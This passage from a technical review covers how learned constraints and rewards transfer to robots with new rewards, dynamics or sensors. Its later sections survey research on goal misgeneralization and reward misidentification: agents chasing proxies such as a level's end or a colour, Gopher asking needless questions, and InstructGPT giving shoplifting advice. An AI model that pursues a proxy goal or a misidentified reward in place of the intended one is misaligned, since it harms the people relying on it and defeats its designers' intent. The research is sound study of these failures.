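| Target, hard constraint | Forbidden | 0.9 | Safe |

Any correction beyond −1.2 would have kept the robot on the safe path in the target, but the demonstrations fit −1.1 just as well as −1,000. Training may well stop near −1.1, because Hugessen and colleagues' algorithm raises a state's cost only while the learner visits it more often than the expert does.

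A version on a small grid shows how small the margin can be. A robot moves up a column of five squares to a goal worth 10. The middle square is forbidden, but the robot can go around it through a second column. With a discount factor of 0.7 and a correction of −3 on the forbidden square, going straight is worth 1.9 when the robot has to choose, and the detour is worth 2.4. Yue and colleagues then doubled the reward to 20 and made some moves partly random. Going straight was now worth 6.8 and the detour 4.0. The larger reward would have been enough without the randomness, because under the source dynamics going straight is worth more than the detour whenever the goal is worth more than about 12.

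An obvious remedy is a much larger penalty. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that this works in principle if the dynamics are deterministic and failure, once unavoidable, comes within a limited time. Under these conditions, above some finite penalty, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever possible, and raising the penalty further does not change the optimal behaviour.

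But the penalty threshold depends on the task. In one of their simulations, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the satellite earned a reward of 1 only at rest in its intended orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When it earned the same reward for being near that orbit at any speed, the penalty had to be about 111. The satellite's dynamics and failure set were the same in both cases.

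The dynamics affect the threshold too. In another example, a robot breaks if it drives off a shelf and hits the floor. The reward deliberately favors falling, since the robot loses 1 per unit of time on the shelf and gains 1 per unit of time while falling. With the paper's settings, the penalty for breaking must exceed about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time, but about 39 if it takes three, because the robot discounts a later crash more heavily. A penalty of 10 would therefore stop the robot from driving off a low shelf but not a high one.

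Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can also lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. Multiplying a learned correction also multiplies its errors, so a small mistaken penalty on a safe state can become large enough to rule that state out.

### What the hard constraint guarantees

Yue and colleagues' lemma concerns state-action pairs that would earn more reward than the expert's choice in both the source and the target. An optimal expert would choose such a pair if it were allowed, so it must be forbidden in both settings. The lemma states that under a hard constraint, a cost function that fits the source demonstrations also keeps the robot away from these pairs in the target. To fit the demonstrations, the function must give each of these pairs a positive cost, and a hard constraint has a budget of zero, so any pair with a positive cost is ruled out whatever the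 target's reward and dynamics are. The lemma requires an accurate estimate of the cost, and Zhang and colleagues note that ICRL methods offer few guarantees of accuracy.

The lemma is useful only if G is non-empty, so Yue and colleagues assume that the forbidden regions of the source and target overlap. Even then, the guarantee does not cover forbidden states that offered the expert no extra reward. Suppose a third path also leads through a forbidden state but earned only 0.5 in the source. The expert would have ignored it anyway, and Yue and colleagues' conditions give no extra cost to an action that earns no more than the expert's choice. If the third path earns 5 in the target, the learned constraint does not block it, and a learned correction might not either. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed the ban on diagonal moves for the same reason.

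Learning a separate cost also takes more data, because the algorithm must first estimate whether each action would earn more than the expert's choice. Ignoring other constants, Yue and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples is 1/(1 − γ)² times the bound for a correction, where γ is the discount factor. That factor is about 11 for γ = 0.7, 100 for 0.9 and 10,000 for 0.99. Since both are upper bounds, the real difference could be smaller.

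The experiment compared the two approaches in four 7-by-7 gridworlds, each with a different arrangement of forbidden squares. In the source, the goal was worth 1 and the robot moved randomly 5 per cent of the time. In the target, it moved randomly 10 per cent of the time and the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 or 15, depending on the grid. The reward correction took fewer rounds of training to reproduce safe behaviour in the source, but in the targets it led to policies that entered forbidden squares. With the separate cost, violations fell to zero in the targets and the reward approached the expert's.

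The result is clear, but the test was hard for corrections because every target raised the reward, which weakens a fixed penalty. An engineer who knew that the goal was now worth seven times as much could have multiplied the correction by seven. If the dynamics had stayed the same, the robot would then have ranked all policies exactly as before.

Another test used a simulated running robot that had to stay out of the region x ≤ −3. The researchers increased its rewards by only 10 per cent and added random noise to its observations. The correction again led to violations, and the separate cost transferred better. Of these experiments, only this one altered the observations, but noise does not change what each variable means. The reward also changed, so the test does not isolate the effect of the observations.

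### Soft constraints

The guarantee depends on the budget being zero. Under a soft constraint the size of the cost matters, and demonstrations determine it only loosely.

Yue and colleagues illustrate this with the column of five squares. If we ignore a discount that affects all the figures equally, the true cost of entering the forbidden square is 1 and the budget is 0.8. A learned cost of 0.85 fits the source demonstrations as well as the true one, since both exceed 0.8. In the target, the move into the square succeeds only 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise the robot slips into the free column. The expected true cost of going straight on is then 0.9, which is still over the budget. But the expected learned cost is 0.765, which is within the budget, so the robot goes straight on.

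A separate cost still has an advantage when only the reward changes, because a given policy's cost does not depend on the reward. On the first grid, with a budget of 0.015, Yue and colleagues raised the value of the goal from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The correction became unsafe at 1.6, while the learned cost remained safe throughout. They also prove that the guarantee holds again if the dynamics stay the same and the best policies in the source are still the best in the target.

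Fixed penalties suit soft constraints poorly even without transfer. Massiani and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to take a rewarding but risky action with a probability of at most 10 per cent. The best policy always takes the risk if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability is equally good, so no penalty makes 10 per cent better than every other probability.

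In practice, a hard constraint is often somewhat soft too, because many algorithms enforce it with a multiplier. When *ILCL* transferred its logical constraints to simulated holes at new angles, the robot broke the true constraint in 63.3 per cent of runs, though mostly by small amounts. The paper attributes this rate partly to counting a run as a violation if it contains a single bad step, and partly to the multiplier, which lets the robot accept violations in exchange for reward.

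### Using a correction as a constraint

Hugessen and colleagues argue that learning a correction loses nothing in transfer. The correction is the same function that ICRL would have learned, apart from its scale, so engineers can use it as a cost in the target and fit a new multiplier there. In the two-path example, the correction of −1.1 becomes a cost of 1.1. The multiplier rises while the robot chooses the dangerous path. Once the multiplier passes about 1.09, the penalty exceeds 1.2 and the robot switches to the safe path.

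If they are right, Yue and colleagues' experiments mainly compare using a learned prohibition as a fixed penalty with enforcing it as a constraint. That seems largely correct, but converting a reward correction into a constraint works only if the correction is zero on safe states, and a correction that fits the demonstrations may not be. Like any learned reward, it can include potential shaping. For the robot with two buttons, the shaped reward included a harmless penalty for pressing button 1 in the aisle, which would ban a safe action if it became a hard constraint.

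Hugessen and colleagues reduce this risk by discouraging negative costs and penalising any cost assigned to the expert's steps. A safe state that the expert never visited can still be given a cost. The researchers also trained and tested each robot in the same setting in their benchmark experiments, so they did not check the claim about transfer.

### Transferable constraint learning

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, tested transferable constraint learning (TCL), which learns a prohibition as part of a reward and then enforces it as a constraint. TCL does not need the task reward in advance. An IRL algorithm infers a single reward that explains all of the expert's behavior. An engineer lists the features that the task involves, such as the positions of a tray and its destination. TCL then searches for the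 reward over those features whose policy is closest to the policy for the full inferred reward, and treats the rest of that reward as the constraint.

In the target, the engineer supplies a new task reward and the training algorithm fits a new multiplier. The cost limit is the highest cost of any single step in the demonstrations, so that everything the expert did stays allowed. One careless step in the demonstrations could therefore loosen the constraint everywhere.

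Jang and colleagues gave the method 32 demonstrations of each of three simulated tasks.

| Task | Constraint | What changed in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying an object on a tray | The object tilts by no more than 15 degrees | Objects, starting points and destinations |
| Following a wall | The distance to the wall stays between 0.1 and 0.15 | The curve of the wall |
| Wiping a surface | The contact force is at least 0.8 | The curve of the surface |

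The paper compares TCL with five other methods, including Anwar and colleagues' ICRL and a simple rule that keeps each feature within the range seen in the demonstrations. TCL had the lowest violation rate in all three tasks. Some of the other methods often reached the goal in the wall and wiping tasks, but only by breaking the constraint. In the tray task, a run counted as a success if the tray and the object reached the destination without a violation. TCL succeeded in up to 89.1 per cent of runs, and the paper reports a lead of up to 72 per cent over ICRL, the next best method. The differences were largest with new objects.

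A separate test by Jang and colleagues, on 100 simple reaching problems, suggests why. They measured the correlation between each method's learned constraint and the true task reward. The correlation was near zero for TCL but high for the other methods, so their constraints still contained part of the old task. Such a constraint can penalise a robot for pursuing a new goal as well as for acting dangerously.

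Jang and colleagues also ran TCL on a real robot arm, which learned with a bar-shaped object and then carried a T-shaped one. They report no violation rates for this demonstration. They did not test a version of TCL that keeps the correction fixed in the target, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from splitting the reward and how much from fitting a new multiplier.

TCL evaluates one state and action at a time, which limits the constraints it can express. *ILCL* tested it on rules about the order of events, such as avoiding blue areas until reaching a green one, and TCL broke the rule in more than 85 per cent of runs in new environments.

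### When the description changes

The source and target gridworlds had the same 49 squares and coordinates, so a robot could look up the old cost or correction for any square. Jang and colleagues' robots also kept the same state variables. A new object might slide differently on the tray, but the software still received the tray's tilt. These experiments therefore support using a separate constraint when the reward or dynamics change. They do not test whether the stored rule still identifies the forbidden state under a new sensor. Where the translation condition fails, no rule using that sensor can do so exactly.

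In the example with two paths, suppose the target rewards are again 2.1 and 0.9, and the robot receives no reward if it stays where it is. A new sensor may cause the old rule to apply to the wrong paths.

| Paths to which the old rule applies | With a hard constraint | With a correction of −1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous path only | Safe path | Dangerous path |
| Both paths | Robot stays put | Dangerous path |
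| Neither path | Dangerous path | Dangerous path |
| Safe path only | Dangerous path | Dangerous path |

The hard constraint prevents a violation in the first two rows, although in the second it also prevents the robot from doing its job. It makes no difference in the last two, where the rule no longer applies to the dangerous path. A correction of −3 would match the hard constraint in every row, but choosing a large enough correction requires knowing the target's rewards, which the hard constraint does not.

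## Do constraints built on shared features carry over?

A hard constraint protects a new robot only if the stored rule still applies to the forbidden states. One way to achieve this is to learn the rule over variables that the old and new robots share. If both use the same position coordinates, a rule about position needs no translation. Someone must still find such variables and check that each one means the same thing on both robots.

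### A position limit on other robots

Anwar and colleagues ran the most direct test, because they transferred a constraint and not just a reward. They learned from a simulated four-legged robot with 113 state variables that the region x < −3 was forbidden, then imposed this constraint on two other robots. One was a point robot rewarded for circling the origin at a distance of 10 units. About 40 per cent of that circle lies in the forbidden region, so the robot could not obey the constraint by accident. The other was the four-legged robot with two of its legs disabled, which changes the dynamics but none of the variables.

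For each robot, the researchers kept the constraint network fixed and trained a new policy under it. They did the same with two simpler methods. The first was an ordinary classifier trained to separate the expert's trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent. The second adapted GAIL, an imitation-learning method, by adding log ζ to the known reward, where ζ is close to zero for state-action pairs that look unlike the expert's.

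On the original robot, the GAIL variant had done as well as ICRL. After the transfer, only the agents with ICRL's constraint reached expert-level performance. (Anwar and colleagues published learning curves averaged over five runs, without a table of final scores.) The other two constraints were much too conservative. Agents with either one committed no violations, but they earned less than an agent with no constraint, whose episodes ended at its first violation.

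### What the choice of coordinates contributed

The point robot has no legs, so it could not supply most of the 113 inputs that the original network needed. Anwar and colleagues explain in a footnote that they repeated the original experiment for this transfer and trained a new network on only the four-legged robot's x and y coordinates. They therefore inferred the constraint again instead of translating it. Inferring it again requires access to the original demonstrations and simulator.

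Choosing x and y as the coordinates solved most of the representation problem in advance. The true limit depends only on x, and both robots measure x, so the translation condition had to hold. The engineers matched the two robots' coordinates themselves by treating them as the same variables. These coordinates could not have expressed a limit on how far the body may tilt. If the robots had measured x from different starting points, the line would have fallen at a different value of x for each robot.

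Dropping the other 111 variables also removed some wrong explanations of the ban, such as a leg posture that goes with walking backwards. Anwar and colleagues did not measure how much this helped.

Shared coordinates were not enough for constraints to carry over, however. On the point robot, the two simpler methods still forbade too much, even though they must also have used x and y, the only variables the robots had in common. One possible reason is that the point robot's circle passes through places the four-legged expert seldom or never visited. A plain classifier can easily label such places as unlike the expert, while ICRL includes a term that favours permitting them.

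The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that ICRL can find a usable boundary in two coordinates that people have already chosen and matched. The damaged robot kept all of its variables, so that half of the test provides little evidence about a change of representation.

### Progress learned from video

When two bodies have no obvious coordinates in common, an algorithm can try to learn some. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) learns a measure of task progress from videos of different bodies doing the same task, without anyone labeling the videos or pairing up their frames.

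The method trains an image encoder φ, a network that turns each frame into a list of 32 numbers. For a frame at position t in one video, training finds the most similar moment in a second video, computed as a weighted average of that video's frames. It then finds the moment in the first video most similar to this average. If the encoder has captured the stages of the task, the search should return to position t. The training loss is (μ − t)², where μ is the expected position of the frame it returns to.

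The reward for a new robot comes from its distance to the goal in the encoder's output:

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ,

where g is the average encoding of the videos' last frames and κ sets the scale.

Zakka and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which an agent sweeps three pieces of debris into a zone. The agents were a short, a medium and a long stick, and a round body with a two-armed gripper. The long stick can sweep all three pieces at once, while the gripper often moves one at a time and took more than twice as long on average. In each test, the encoder learned from 1,000 demonstrations by each of three bodies, and the fourth body trained on the resulting reward. That body learned faster with this reward than with the other learned rewards, one of which came from the earlier *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces*. In another test, videos of human hands produced a reward that trained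 a simulated robot arm to push an object.

The method assumes that all the videos show the same task, pass through the same stages and end in success, so it can use the order of the frames to match them across videos. The encoder always took an image as input, and the policies read a separate list of positions and distances that people had chosen, so the bodies changed much more than the sensors did.

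Zakka and colleagues tested only rewards, and this kind of reward is poorly suited to expressing a prohibition. Suppose the sweeping agent must keep off a strip of floor. Debris that crosses the strip gets as close to the goal as debris that goes around it. If every demonstrator avoided the strip, no frame shows an agent on it, so the encoder's output there is an extrapolation. Similarly, when a robot arm in one of the paper's examples collided with a drawer instead of opening it, the learned reward still gave it partial credit for approaching the drawer. Zakka and colleagues count this as an advantage because partial credit speeds up learning, but a safety constraint has to treat the collision differently from the approach.

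### One abstract state for several robots

*Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) uses lists of state variables instead of video. Its method, TraIRL, compresses the states of several source robots into one short list of numbers, the *abstract state*, and learns a reward over it. In the paper's example, robots with different disabled legs move their legs differently, but their torsos move in much the same way, so a reward based on the torso could suit all of them.

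A single encoder produces the abstract state for every source robot, and a separate decoder for each robot has to reconstruct the original state from it. This favours information that is useful across robots. A discriminator learns to tell the experts' abstract states from the learner's, and its gradients also update the encoder. A small reward network learns to match the discriminator, and the learner trains on that reward. In the target domain, a new policy trains on this learned reward without access to the true reward.

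The table gives the average true reward that these policies earned in the target. The best rival is the highest-scoring of three other transfer methods.

| Source robots | Target robot | TraIRL | Best rival | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runners, one with the rear leg disabled, one with the front | Runner with both legs working | 5,835 | 4,513 | 6,420 |
| Four-legged robots with legs 1 and 2, or 0 and 3, disabled | Legs 1 and 3 disabled | 2,918 | 2,585 | 3,369 |
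| The same four-legged robots | Legs 0 and 2 disabled | 3,157 | 2,618 | 3,591 |
| Four-legged robots with legs 0 and 1, or 0 and 3, disabled | Only leg 0 working | 152 | 169 | 1,655 |

The fourth row shows a test that was designed to fail. Neither source robot could use leg 0, so the experts' behaviour contained no information about running on it. Adding one demonstration from the target raised TraIRL's score from 152 to 1,397.

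In all four rows, the source and target robots have the same state variables, and only the dynamics differ. Gui and Doshi also tried one transfer in which the variables changed, from four-legged robots with 27 variables to the two-legged runner with 17. The old encoder cannot take the runner's state as input, so they trained a new one. To align the two encoders, they translated the runner's abstract state into a state of the four-legged robot, encoded that state with the old encoder, and required the result to match the original abstract state.

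With one expert demonstration from the runner, the new policy scored 5,379, or 84 per cent of the expert's score. Without any demonstration it scored 4,822, but an engineer had to specify that success meant a high forward speed, and the algorithm then replaced the speed in the learner's own recordings with an expert-like value. Because the task is to run forwards, this comes close to stating the reward.

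A constraint would be harder to transfer this way, because one safe demonstration shows some permitted states but not how far the permitted region extends. Specifying a forbidden value by hand would amount to writing the constraint for the new robot.

The learned abstraction may also omit information that a constraint depends on. Gui and Doshi raised and lowered each state variable in turn and compared the resulting encodings. Forward speed affected the encodings most for both kinds of robot, which suits a running task. But a variable can matter to safety without helping to distinguish good runners from bad ones. Gui and Doshi warn that the abstraction can suppress features the target task requires. When they transferred a reward from feeding a person to scratching an itch, the policy scored −20.1. Adding a bonus for reaching the new goal raised the score to −3.8, compared with −1.2 for the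 expert.

Their theorem would not rule out such an omission. It guarantees transfer, as they define it, if the source and target experts visit similar abstract states. Similarity is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Checking this requires expert data from the target, which a user would normally lack. The distance is also an average, so rare events barely affect it. If a policy spends 1 per cent of its time in a forbidden state one unit from the nearest permitted one, correcting this would move the distribution by only 0.01. Gui and Doshi measured distances of 0.55 to 0.81 between source and target experts.

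### Separate encodings of dynamics and goal

TraIRL assumes that the sources and target have the same goal or very similar ones. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) addresses targets that pair the dynamics of one source with the goal of another. For example, the sources might include a robot with a damaged leg running backwards and an undamaged one running forwards, while the target is the damaged robot running forwards. The method learns separate encodings for the dynamics and the goal so that it can take each from a different source.

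Training uses two losses. The first applies to pairs of expert states. In the dynamics encoding, it pulls two states together if they share the same dynamics and task stage but have different goals, and pushes other pairs apart. In the goal encoding, it does the same for states that share a goal and stage but have different dynamics. The second loss makes expert states more similar to one another than to the learner's states, within each encoding and stage. The reward for a state is its similarity to the average expert encoding of the target's dynamics plus its similarity to the average expert encoding of the target's goal, both at the current stage.

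The method needs every state to be labelled with its dynamics, its goal and its *phase*, which is one of 20 stages of the behaviour. Engineers write the rules for assigning phases before training, using quantities such as joint positions, speeds and elapsed time. They can write different rules for different dynamics, because a robot with three disabled legs moves differently from a healthy one at the same stage. These rules determine which moments correspond, whereas XIRL relies on the order of the frames. Clustering the joint readings recovered the dynamics labels with 95.6 per cent accuracy, but the method has no similar way to recover phases.

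The method also needs *anchors*, which are expert states from the target. In the main experiments, they made up 20 per cent of the states in one target demonstration. With these anchors, ConTraIRL earned 93 to 97 per cent of the expert's reward on four simulated robots. The two strongest competing methods that the paper highlights, SFM and PCIL, earned 88 to 92 per cent, and TraIRL earned 50 to 57 per cent. SFM matches the long-run features of the expert's behaviour without learning a reward, and PCIL rewards similarity to the expert in a single encoding. When the goal stayed fixed and only the dynamics varied, TraIRL did as well as ConTraIRL, so the separate encodings help mainly with new combinations.

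The scores depend heavily on the anchors. The next table shows the share of the expert's reward that each method earned on the two-legged runner with fewer anchors.

| Method | 20% anchors | 10% | 5% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTraIRL | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| PCIL | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| SFM | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| TraIRL | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Every method failed without anchors, even though the target's dynamics and goal had each appeared in the sources. Gui and colleagues explain that combining them in a new way can lead to states that appear in no source demonstration, and they consider transfer without target data out of scope.

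One experiment by Gui and colleagues comes close to testing a constraint. A simulated robot arm was supposed to feed a person, give them a drink or scratch an itch while avoiding a pillar that stood in one of ten positions. In new combinations of pillar position and task, ConTraIRL completed 62 per cent of attempts, compared with 31 per cent for SFM. But success depended only on completing the task, and the paper gives no separate count of collisions, so the result does not show whether the arm learned to avoid the pillar.

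The method also has no clear place to store a general prohibition. A rule such as "never touch the person's face with the arm" holds for every pillar position and every task, so it belongs neither to the dynamics nor to the goal. The second loss could still capture the rule, because only learners would break it, but it would do so by somewhat lowering the reward near the face, which has all the weaknesses of a fixed penalty.

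The separation is incomplete, since a simple classifier could predict the goal from the dynamics encoding 43.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. The source and target robots also had the same state variables, as in nearly all of TraIRL's tests, so these experiments changed what the robots could do and had to do, but not how their states were represented.

### Features that people teach

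A person can supply the missing correspondence directly. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), people teach a robot one feature at a time. Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee over a laptop and its owner pushes the arm aside. If none of the robot's features explains the push, the robot prompts the owner for *feature traces*. To give one, the owner moves the arm to where the missing feature is strong, such as above the laptop, and then guides it steadily to where the feature is absent.

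A neural network learns the feature from the order of the states in each trace. For any two states s and s′, the model takes the probability that a person would rank s higher as

P(s > s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′)),

where φ is the feature. Training raises this probability whenever s came earlier in the trace. It also pushes the starting states of different traces towards one common value and their end states towards another. A short trace provides a lot of data, since the average trace in the robot experiments had 39 states, which makes 741 pairs. Once the robot has the feature, it returns to the original push and works out how much weight the feature should have in the reward.

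In tests with a real seven-joint arm, rewards learned in this way were closer to the true ones than rewards that a neural network learned from full demonstrations, whatever the amount of data. Twelve volunteers also taught three features in a simulator. Their features were less accurate than an expert's on average, though the difference was not statistically significant. They still gave better rewards than expert demonstrations on the real arm. Nearly all the volunteers had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to rewards whose features all have to be taught from scratch. The extended method usually beat learning from demonstrations alone, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

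Even here, engineers had to narrow down the inputs. The raw state consisted of 27 numbers for the positions of the joints and objects, together with the orientation of the hand. Spurious correlations made it hard to train on both, so Bobu and colleagues used only positions or only orientations for each feature. Anwar and colleagues similarly kept only x and y.

These experiments all used one type of arm and tested only rewards. Bobu and colleagues warn that people may find it cumbersome to teach discontinuous features such as constraints. Learning from a trace depends on the feature falling gradually, but a prohibition applies fully on one side of a boundary and not at all on the other. A network taught a prohibition this way would learn a gradual change instead of a sharp boundary.

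A more promising approach would be to teach a gradual feature, such as closeness to the laptop, and let a constraint-inference algorithm find the threshold. After a change of sensor, the owner could teach closeness again on the new robot and keep the old threshold, but both versions of the feature would need the same scale. Suppose each version falls evenly from 1 above the laptop to 0 at the end of the trace, and the constraint forbids values above 0.5. If the owner ended the old traces 30 cm from the laptop and the new ones at 50 cm, the forbidden radius would grow from 15 cm to 25 cm. If the lengths were reversed, the radius would shrink from 25 cm to 15 cm and the robot could come too close. Ending every trace at the same distance from the laptop would prevent this.

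### Policies that receive only rewards

The policy by Byrd and colleagues that new colours barely affected does not need to match state variables, because it uses the reward as the shared variable. An agent can learn a lot from past rewards and actions. For example, if the reward falls after a left turn, the agent can infer that it should have gone right.

This independence reduces the policy's performance. It reached 95 per cent of the score of a policy with full state information when moving a point to a target, 70 per cent in the racing game and 66 per cent when balancing a pole on a cart. In a six-dimensional version of the point task, it earned only 57 per cent of the maximum reward, because a single number gives little information about a position in six dimensions. The policy also needs a reward that changes continually as the agent moves, and the same dynamics in the source and target.

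The policy trained in the flat racing game worked without retraining in a three-dimensional version of the game. It also drove a simulated mobile robot through digital scans of two real buildings. In the buildings, though, the software still had to calculate the reward from the robot's position relative to recorded waypoints. Byrd and colleagues assume that a real robot could get its position from a localisation system. The engineers who define the reward in both settings therefore supply the correspondence between the two.

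When the target provides no reward signal, a network can estimate one from the new sensor. Byrd and colleagues tested this on the pole-balancing task, after replacing the state variables with images. They collected 100,000 samples and trained one network to estimate the reward and another to estimate the full state. The reward-based policy scored 736 with estimated rewards, compared with 836 with true ones. The state-based policy fell from 915 with true states to 189 with estimated ones, about the same as random actions. With limited data, the reward was much easier to estimate from an image than the five numbers that make up the state.

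They did not test costs, and a policy that reads only past costs would be a poor way to enforce a hard constraint. The cost stays at zero until the first violation, so the robot would have to break the rule to find out where it applies. The comparison of the two estimators is more useful because it suggests that after a change of sensor, engineers could train a network to recognise forbidden situations directly, without reconstructing everything the old sensor measured. If the old and new sensors ran side by side for a while, the old constraint could label the new readings. But forbidden situations are rare in a careful robot's recordings. If one reading in 10,000 showed one, 100,000 readings would contain about ten examples.

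## What happens when the learner picked up the wrong feature?

A network trained to recognise forbidden situations through a new sensor may instead learn to recognise something that usually accompanies them. Suppose everyone in a warehouse wears an orange vest, and the expert in the recordings kept away from people. The rules "keep away from people" and "keep away from orange" fit these recordings equally well. Orange is then a *proxy feature*, one that coincides with the intended feature in training but may not coincide with it later. A robot that learned the rule about orange can still drive as skilfully as ever, but it may drive right up to a visitor without a vest, and it won't pass a stack of orange crates.

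*Goal misgeneralization* is a failure in which a trained agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Most experiments on it concern goals rather than constraints, and leave the format of the agent's inputs unchanged.

### Telling a wrong goal from a loss of skill

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the failure by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ. Either the policy is an *agent* that pursues some reward function R, or it is a *device* that follows some fixed rule d with no goal behind it. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability:

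p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions,

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over rules,

where η is the prior probability of each reward function or rule. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent exceeds p_device on average for its trajectories there.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a small grid where any accessible square could be the goal. After the goal moved, one policy still walked to the old location. Its path had a probability of about e⁻¹⁴ under the agent explanation and about e⁻³⁰ under the device explanation, so the policy was almost certainly pursuing a goal. Another policy had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started somewhere else. The probability that it was an agent was only 7 per cent. In large environments the sums become intractable, and the definition sets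 no threshold for how low the reward has to be.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the model must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it perform the task well. Their definition does not assume reinforcement learning, so it also covers language models. In all these accounts, the feedback during training was correct but fitted more than one goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a formal version of this idea: if the training conditions cannot distinguish the designers' utility function from a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that optimises the different one outside those conditions.

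### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues mainly tested agents in games with randomly generated levels, so that the agents could not memorise them. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, even though the training levels had varied widely in other respects. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent miss it far less often, and higher percentages helped more.

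A mouse that trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Even when the cheese was scattered over a region near the corner during training, the mouse relied on location until that region was quite large. In another maze, where position gave no clue, the mouse trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, so the choice was wrong only because the designer intended otherwise.

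The proxy can also be a useful step towards the goal. In a maze with keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, which took one key each. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

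These agents consist of two networks, a policy that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the two had learned different proxies. The critic's estimate was high at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and it peaked just in front of the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the policy kept moving right, passing through the wall all 114 times. If it had shared the critic's proxy, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. An engineer who inspected only the critic would therefore have identified the wrong proxy for the agent's behavior.

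Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how predictable such preferences are. They trained 108 maze agents to reach one coloured shape, or two in succession, and then tested each agent in 276 kinds of maze offering a choice of two objects. They fitted a single score for each object to some of an agent's choices. For about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem, so the favoured proxy seems to depend on details of the set-up. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value the second goal's new feature much less.

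### Shields, partners and a needless question

In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can pick up a shield, which destroys the next monster that hits it. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were worth having. In 200-step episodes, the monsters were often all gone after a while, but the agent kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. An over-conservative constraint would similarly keep an agent cautious after the danger had passed. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and did not make this mistake.

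In a three-dimensional world, another agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a partner that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed this one too and did far worse than a random policy, although its inputs included the reward it had just received. In a separate test, they flipped the agent's view vertically, and it got stuck near the top of the map. The flip only recodes what the agent sees, but it left the agent without any coherent behaviour, so Shah and colleagues do not count this failure as goal misgeneralization.

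Their language-model case involved Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten example dialogues in which the model asked for the values of two unknown variables in an arithmetic expression and then gave the answer. When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher tended to ask a needless question first. For 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" It behaved as if the goal were to ask at least one question before answering. Gopher had no reward signal to learn from in this case, only ten examples that all happened to require questions.

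InstructGPT may be another case. It was fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative whatever the question. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded such advice.

A learner can use even a question's label as a proxy. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40 to 63 per cent, while accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 40 per cent to zero. They built the model to fail in this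 way, so the result doesn't show how common such failures are. It does show that changing only a question's label can determine whether a model uses a skill it has.

### Rewards learned from preferences

In the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, the reward was correct, but the policy learned something else. A learned reward can also depend on a proxy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this with simulated robots. The networks learned the reward from pairs of trajectories, with a label on each pair showing which trajectory was better. They used the same probability model that Bobu and colleagues used to rank pairs of states, with a trajectory's total learned reward in place of the feature. The labels came from the true reward, so the researchers could check the outcome.

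They call it *reward misidentification* when a learned reward has a low error on new comparisons but leads to bad behaviour once a policy optimises it. The table shows results with 52,326 training comparisons. The last two columns give the success rates of policies trained on the learned reward and on the true one.

| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
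|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy higher than the good one, so the policies had optimised it successfully and the reward was at fault.

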